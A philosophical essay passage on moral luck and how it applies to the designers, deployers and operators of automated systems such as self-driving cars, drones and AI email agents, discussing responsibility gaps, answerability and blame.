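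Critics who call causal luck redundant are right that the influences on our actions come from character and circumstances. But these might influence a choice without determining it, and we cannot tell whether they determine it just by listing them. That question is central to debates about determinism, so causal luck may still deserve its own name.

### The extensionless point

By now Nagel has found luck in every part of an action. He concludes that the area of genuine agency, and therefore of legitimate moral judgment, seems to shrink to an "extensionless point". He traces the problem to two ways of seeing ourselves. From the inside, we distinguish what we do from what happens to us, and we extend this view to others when we praise or blame them. From the outside, actions are events and people are things, and we can deplore or celebrate them but not blame them.

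Nagel believes that in a sense the problem has no solution, but he still holds people responsible, and Hartman describes him as endorsing a paradox. Galen Strawson accepts the sceptical conclusion that nobody can be morally responsible for anything. The reasoning is that if luck must play no part, people could be responsible only if they had created themselves from nothing, which is impossible.

Compatibilists, who think free will is possible even if determinism is true, reply that we can control our actions without controlling what caused them. Many of them judge control by asking whether the person could recognize good reasons and act on them. If the collaborator had this ability, he controlled what he did, although he chose neither his upbringing nor his country's government. If something had taken the ability away, he would have an excuse. This test is an attempt at the more refined condition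 of control that Nagel thought we could not have. Its results are sensible, but it does not by itself explain why learning about someone's terrible childhood weakens our urge to blame them even when they could tell right from wrong.

Incompatibilists think that determinism would rule out free will. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe we have free will, so they hold that earlier events do not determine all our choices. But an undetermined choice may look even more like luck. Robert Kane answers that if my own efforts and intentions caused my choice, it was not a fluke, even if I could have chosen differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia's objection is that the choice still depends on factors beyond my control.

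Other libertarians try to eliminate causal luck more directly by holding that the person, and not any earlier event, causes the choice. They still need to explain why causing something in this special way amounts to controlling it, and the reasons available to people when they choose remain partly a matter of luck. Nagel did not expect indeterminism to help, because an undetermined act, seen from outside, is also just part of the course of events.

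### Can we reject outcome luck alone?

Hartman reports that the most popular position in the debate is to reject resultant moral luck and accept the circumstantial and constitutive kinds. On this view, Killer and Merely Reckless are equally blameworthy. No Start is less blameworthy than either, because she never drove, and Works Tonight and Scarred Childhood are less blameworthy still, because they never intended to drive.

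People often defend this position by saying it would be unfair to blame Killer more than Merely Reckless. Hartman asks what makes it fair to blame Merely Reckless more than Works Tonight. He suggests it is fair because her drunk driving depended on something she freely did and she had a fair opportunity to avoid it. But both conditions also hold for the death Killer caused. It depended on her decision to drive, it was foreseeable, and she could have avoided it by staying sober. In one respect, luck in outcomes seems fairer than luck in circumstances, because we can choose not to risk killing a pedestrian but often cannot choose which moral tests we face.

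Philip Swenson, developing a suggestion by Roger Crisp, argues that luck in circumstances is less unfair than it looks. Alice walks along a river and finds a drowning child, while Claire takes a similar walk and finds no one. Suppose Alice has a 90% chance of rescuing the child, and will deserve 10 units of praise if she does and 90 units of blame if she doesn't. Her expected desert is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as Claire's, so only Alice's own free action can make her deserve more or less than Claire. Hartman doubts that praise and blame are fine-grained enough for these sums to balance for everyone. Another objection is that Alice did not choose to take the gamble.

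If Hartman is right, anyone who objects to outcome luck as unfair must either object to all moral luck, as Nagel or Strawson would have it, or drop the objection. A selective view could still be defended in other ways. Eduardo Rivera-López argues that we should accept moral luck only where we could not hold people responsible without it. We need circumstances in order to act at all, but we can blame people for their actions however things turn out. *What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* rejects this argument because it could equally support accepting outcome luck and rejecting circumstantial luck. Possible results also shape what people can set out to do, and we could hold people responsible without the particular circumstances that formed their dispositions.

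The same paper also defends selective views by arguing that in cases of outcome luck, we judge the very thing that was a matter of luck, such as the pedestrian's death. The collaborator's bad luck was circumstantial. He happened to be in Germany, but we blame him for what he did there, which he controlled.

*What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* applies this distinction to three assassins from an earlier argument by Hartman. Sneezy has a sneezing fit and cannot fire, Off-Target fires but a bird stops the bullet, and Bullseye kills her victim. Hartman argued that if luck can make Off-Target more blameworthy than Sneezy, it can make Bullseye more blameworthy than Off-Target. The paper replies that Off-Target controlled whether she fired, but neither she nor Bullseye controlled whether the bullet hit.

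This distinction is coherent, and it fits Hanna's point that people can control what they do in circumstances they did not choose. But it assumes that we can be blameworthy only for what we directly control. Otsuka would deny that, because Bullseye freely took the risk of killing someone. The distinction also does not quite support the popular position, because the paper groups constitutive luck with outcome luck. If a man is cowardly by nature, his cowardice is both his bad luck and what we judge. The paper reduces this conflict by counting traits acquired through upbringing, like those of the twins, as circumstantial luck.

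A selective view also needs a clear boundary between circumstances and outcomes, and the drivers' case shows that one is hard to find. Hartman notes that No Start and Merely Reckless did the same thing with different results if actions are purely mental events, but faced different circumstances if actions are bodily movements. Someone who rejects only outcome luck must therefore decide what an action is before judging whether No Start is as blameworthy as Merely Reckless. Talbert raised a similar complaint against outcome luck itself, finding it implausible that we need a theory of causation to decide how much blame two assassins deserve.

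## How the four kinds apply to designers, deployers and operators

An automated system involves people in at least three roles. Designers build it, deployers decide to put it into use, and operators use it or supervise it while it runs. Someone who buys a self-driving car and rides in it is both deployer and operator. The European Union's AI Act divides the roles a little differently. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the Act, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market is its provider, and whoever uses it is a deployer. The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee those systems.

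### The responsibility gap

If a crane moves just as its manual describes and hits someone, we hold the operator responsible. If its brakes fail, the operator has an excuse, and we hold whoever built or maintained it responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that learning machines, such as those based on neural networks, no longer fit this pattern, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, even in principle, what such a machine will do, and so neither is morally responsible for it. Matthias thought society could either stop using these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and nobody meets the usual conditions for being morally responsible.

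Two of those conditions, according to Goetze (2022) in *Mind the Gap*, are that the person had control over what happened and that they knew, or should have known, that it could happen. Suppose an armed drone mistakes a village for an insurgent base and kills a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. The drone has no intentions and does not respond to moral reasons. The programmers, the officers who ordered its use and the soldiers who switched it on can all say that they neither intended the killing nor foresaw it.

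The Control Principle implies the gap in such a case. If nobody controlled the girl's death, nobody is to blame for it, though somebody may be to blame for an earlier decision, such as releasing the drone without proper tests. Anyone who blames the programmers more because the girl died is accepting moral luck. So if people lose a morally important kind of control by relying on technology, and we are still right to hold them responsible for the results, moral luck will become more common.

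How much more common moral luck becomes as people delegate to automated systems depends on how much control responsibility requires. A driver who follows a navigation system no longer chooses the route but still chooses whether to trust the directions. If control over that choice is enough for responsibility, delegation changes little. If the driver needs control over every turn, then the more people delegate, the more often we must either accept moral luck or excuse them.

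### Car users and bad luck

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked whether the user of a self-driving car should take the blame when it crashes, assuming that such cars would be safer than the average human driver. One option is to give users a duty to watch the road and intervene. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept this duty only while users have a real chance of preventing accidents, and they doubt that this will last. Between 2005 and 2009, German cars had an accident that injured someone about once every 1.46 million kilometres. A safer car would crash even less often, and few people can stay alert for an emergency that comes once in two million kilometres. They argue that the state defames people if it blames them for failing to do what people typically cannot do.

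Another option is to hold users responsible for taking the risk of using an autonomous car at all. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin approve of this if all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. They reject blaming only the person whose car crashes, because that person did nothing different from other users and was "simply unlucky".

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also use the case to attack Nagel's claim that bad luck adds to a driver's blame only if the driver was already at fault. Even the most careful driver knowingly puts other people at some risk, so perhaps no driver is ever entirely without fault. They think it absurd that luck should have no effect on blame when a driver is faultless but a large effect when the driver is even slightly at fault.

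Nagel's formula of fault multiplied by harm gives him a partial answer. Under it, blame for a death rises gradually with the degree of fault, so a very slight fault earns much less blame than recklessness. He would still have to explain why the ordinary risk of driving is not a fault.

Story (2022), in *Driving with the Machine*, is more willing to accept moral luck for users. He describes riding in a Tesla with its owner, Charlie, who let the software drive and took the wheel when it made mistakes. Story compares this to teamwork, in which people can deserve praise or blame for things their partners did. His most convincing case is a negligent user whose inattention leads to a crash, a version of Nagel's careless driver in which software controls the car. Story allows that designers are often better candidates for blame because, unlike drivers, they have time to think.

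Charlie said he would feel "100% responsible" if he hit someone while not paying attention, and "at least mostly responsible" even if he had been paying attention. The second feeling resembles agent-regret. Story thinks a blameless user should feel something like this, and finds something unsavoury in a user who reacts to a crash as a spectator would.

### One owner and a fleet

Luck can affect an owner and a company very differently, even when the risk per trip is the same. Suppose each trip in a self-driving car has a one-in-a-million chance of harming somebody, independently of the others. An owner who makes 500 trips has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^500, or about 0.05%, of causing harm. A company whose fleet makes 10 million trips should expect ten harms, and its chance of causing none is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 0.005%.

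An owner whose car hurts someone has been very unlucky. The company, however, could be practically certain that its cars would hurt somebody. Luck affects only who is hurt and how many people are hurt (between 4 and 16, with a probability of about 96%). The company therefore cannot excuse itself by saying it was bad luck that anyone was hurt. That does not prove it did wrong, since human drivers might have hurt twice as many people on the same trips.

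Twenty thousand owners making 500 trips each would also make 10 million trips and could expect ten harms between them. If we blamed each owner for what their own car did, about ten would take all the blame for a risk that 20,000 people took equally. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject this arrangement.

In a real fleet, harms may not be independent, because all the cars can run the same software. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, the fault would cause harm on one trip in 10,000, and the cars are otherwise harmless. The average risk is still one in a million per trip, and the expected number of harms is still ten. But the company now has a 99% chance of causing no harms and a 1% chance of causing about a thousand. Two companies could release equally well-tested updates and have very different records, so luck in outcomes again matters a great deal, for the designer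 as well as the deployer.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also discuss an objection to allowing self-driving cars at all. Patrick Lin worries that if the cars cut annual road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000, they might save 20,000 people but kill 4,000 others who would have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that a safety measure is in people's interest if it lowers their risk at the time of the decision to introduce it, even if it later harms a few of them, as a seatbelt might. The reply would fail if the cars increased the risk for some identifiable group, such as cyclists.

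### Answering for harm without blame

Perhaps we can hold people responsible for unlucky outcomes without blaming them. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. He calls this strict moral answerability because it does not require fault. It differs from strict liability in law because someone who took proper care can still escape blame. Williams's lorry driver, for example, is answerable to the child's parents. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, and it would be disrespectful to say that the accident had nothing to do with him.

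Kiener then replaces the lorry driver with Carol, who designs software for a self-driving car, and Dan, who owns the car. Carol's software speeds the car up when its sensors detect a clear road, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for safe conditions. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Both the software and the tyres were necessary for the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for all of it. He takes from Zimmerman the point that one person's share of responsibility does not shrink when another person is also responsible.

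Answerability still depends on luck. In another of Kiener's cases, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car accelerate, and if it hadn't, a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have. Kiener concludes that only Dan is answerable. Carol's system was just as defective either way, and she did not control whether Dan's settings caused the crash first. But a defender of the Control Principle can accept this luck, because it affects what people must answer for (the scope of their responsibility, in Zimmerman's terms) and not how much blame they deserve (its degree).

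David Shoemaker, another theorist of responsibility, objects that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and that a harm nobody could have foreseen doesn't reflect anyone's judgment. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that people with a duty to guard against a type of harm had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, even if they could do nothing when the harm occurred. This explains why we might ask the lorry driver about his precautions, but it is less clear why he should have to answer for the death itself once everyone knows that his precautions were adequate.

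Baum and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. Their example is a research leader who lets an agent manage her correspondence. She cannot approve every message without losing the benefit of the agent, so she writes instructions in advance about its purposes, its limits and when it must consult her. She then reviews what it has done and revises the instructions. Over a week, the agent might have a sensible reason for declining each meeting but turn away mostly students who need supervision.

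Baum and colleagues say that this arrangement redistributes moral luck without eliminating it. The luck now lies in whether the leader's instructions happened to cover the cases that arose, rather than in whether the agent happened to act well on a particular occasion. A colleague might write the same instructions but have students who always book well ahead. Nothing would go wrong for him, though neither he nor the leader controlled when students would ask.

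Baum and colleagues argue that the leader owes a neglected student an answer whether or not she was at fault. She is open to blame only if she cannot justify or excuse what happened, for instance by showing that she could not reasonably have anticipated the problem. If her instructions were adequate but the system failed to follow them, the provider must answer too. They think this distinction between answering and being blamed prevents people from turning bad luck into fault. Hindsight bias may make that difficult, since whoever reviews the instructions will already know which case they missed.

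### The operator on shift

Luck in circumstances is easiest to see with operators. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns supervising driverless lorries from a control room. They have the same training and temperament, and either would freeze for ten seconds on hearing an unfamiliar alarm. The alarm sounds during Ana's shift, while Ben is at home. She freezes, and a lorry hits a cyclist.

Their situations resemble those of the collaborator and the emigrant, although much less is at stake morally. Zimmerman's reasoning implies that Ben is as blameworthy as Ana, because he would have reacted the same way. On Hanna's view, we can assess only Ana's response, because Ben had nothing to respond to. But Ana may not deserve blame either. If almost anyone would have frozen, she had no real chance to prevent the accident, and by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's standard it would be wrong to blame her, so her terrible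 luck would not be moral luck.

The question is harder if Ana missed the alarm because she was watching a film. If Ben also watches films at work but no alarm has ever sounded on his shifts, the two have done the same wrong with different results, which is resultant luck. If Ben has not yet worked a shift but would watch films when he did, the difference between them is circumstantial luck. Someone who accepts circumstantial moral luck but rejects resultant moral luck would have to judge Ben more harshly once he had watched films on his first shift, even if no alarm sounded.

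Ana's case also differs from the collaborator's because other people arranged her circumstances to run the system. The deployer decided how long her shifts last and how many lorries she watches. Designers chose the alarms, and Kiener notes that an interface's design affects how many alerts users get and how attentive they are. What is luck for the operator may therefore have been under someone else's control. If Ana froze because the deployer had never let her practise, the deployer may be to blame even if she is not.

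Designers and deployers have luck in their circumstances too. An engineer who would have approved badly tested braking software might spend her whole career working on car radios.

### Character in people and machines

Constitutive luck can affect how carefully designers work. An engineer who is anxious by nature may test everything twice, while an equally conscientious but more trusting colleague misses a fault. On Kiener's account, constitutive luck can also affect designers' duties, because people's obligations to guard against harm depend partly on the skills they have or should have. A gifted engineer may therefore have to answer for a failure that a less able colleague had no duty to prevent.

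Courtenage (2023) makes a different argument about character, applied to machines, in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*. He accepts that an intelligent machine might choose its actions, but its designers determined the beliefs and desires behind its choices. He compares the machine to a covertly manipulated person, whom we would normally excuse. Machines might be responsible if their designers specified them loosely enough to leave them sufficient freedom. Companies are artificial too, but Courtenage thinks they can be responsible because their decisions depend on their human members. A company that designs or deploys a system could therefore be to blame in its own right.

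The argument that a machine is not to blame because it did not choose its character has little bearing on the luck of its designers. People did not choose their original temperaments either, so anyone who excuses machines for this reason but still blames people must explain why it matters that a machine's character came from a designer rather than from genes and upbringing. One possible answer is that the designer had intentions and can be asked about them, whereas nobody intended a person's genes.

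Baum and colleagues use "constitutive luck" in another sense. Citing the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, they say that having any role involves accepting a share of it. A deployer therefore accepts the chance that something will go wrong in that role. This seems closer to luck in outcomes or circumstances than to luck in temperament. It is also less troubling than Nagel's version when people choose their roles freely, because nobody chooses a temperament in advance. An employee whose manager assigns her to supervise a system has accepted much less of this risk than someone who chose the role.

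### Causes that predate the machine

A designer's careless decision has causes, such as a deadline, poor training or an impatient manager, and those causes have earlier causes. If such a history excuses designers, it should also excuse people who do not work with computers. Luck in prior causes is therefore a general problem about blame, and automated systems do not make it worse.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion without naming causal luck. She accepts that AI systems cannot deserve blame and that responsibility gaps therefore arise, but denies that AI created the problem, because people's judgments did not consistently follow control even before AI. She cites Williams and Nagel on luck in outcomes, and experiments in which people hold someone responsible for a vicious act even when they believe that earlier causes determined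 it.

Gogoshin also doubts that blame does as much good as its defenders assume, since people may learn to avoid blame instead of caring about the harm they do. She borrows an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller, in which managers in Toyota's early years punished individual workers for mistakes, so workers hid small problems until they became large ones. The company later treated reports of problems as useful information and looked for deeper causes, and its cars became known for their quality. Gogoshin wants the people an AI system affects to have a say before anyone deploys it, based on its error rate and whether it serves the public interest.

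The Toyota example is a good reason not to rely on blame to make systems safer. But it does not settle whether a careless worker deserved blame, which is what the Control Principle is about.

### A gap or an abundance

Huzeyfe Demirtas argues that the responsibility gap is inevitable, unproblematic and not new. Goetze agrees that it is not new, since a car or a pet dog can also cause harm when nobody is clearly responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues more cautiously that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap need not be a problem if they do. According to *Uncovering the gap* (2025), the problem reduces either to the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a result or to the question of whether groups can be responsible.

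Kiener thinks we have too much responsibility to deal with, not too little. Engineers, testers, regulators, executives and users all have duties to guard against harm, and many of them contribute to any given crash. We cannot practically demand answers from all of them, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Demirtas and Kiener disagree less than it seems if Demirtas means blameworthiness and Kiener means answerability. Carol and Dan can both owe the victim an explanation although neither deserves blame. The remaining dispute is whether explanations are enough. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the debate to an older question about how much attitudes such as resentment matter. Kiener allows blame when the answers reveal a fault, but he challenges his critics to say what else we would need it for if we had a fair system for demanding answers.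 A critic could reply that victims of a serious harm lose something an explanation does not replace when there is nobody they can justifiably resent.

One way out of Kiener's dilemma is for somebody to volunteer to take responsibility. David Enoch argues that the lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but can and should become responsible by taking responsibility. Many philosophers doubt that a declaration can create responsibility that did not already exist. Kiener answers that the volunteer was already answerable, and that by volunteering they permit others to single them out without injustice. Goetze goes further and thinks computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility for harm their systems cause, even when they are not to blame, because of their special connection to what they built.

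Gogoshin warns that taking responsibility for something does not give a person control over it, and that some people are much better placed than others to make amends. A company can compensate a victim and change its software, whereas Ana can apologize but cannot redesign the alarm.
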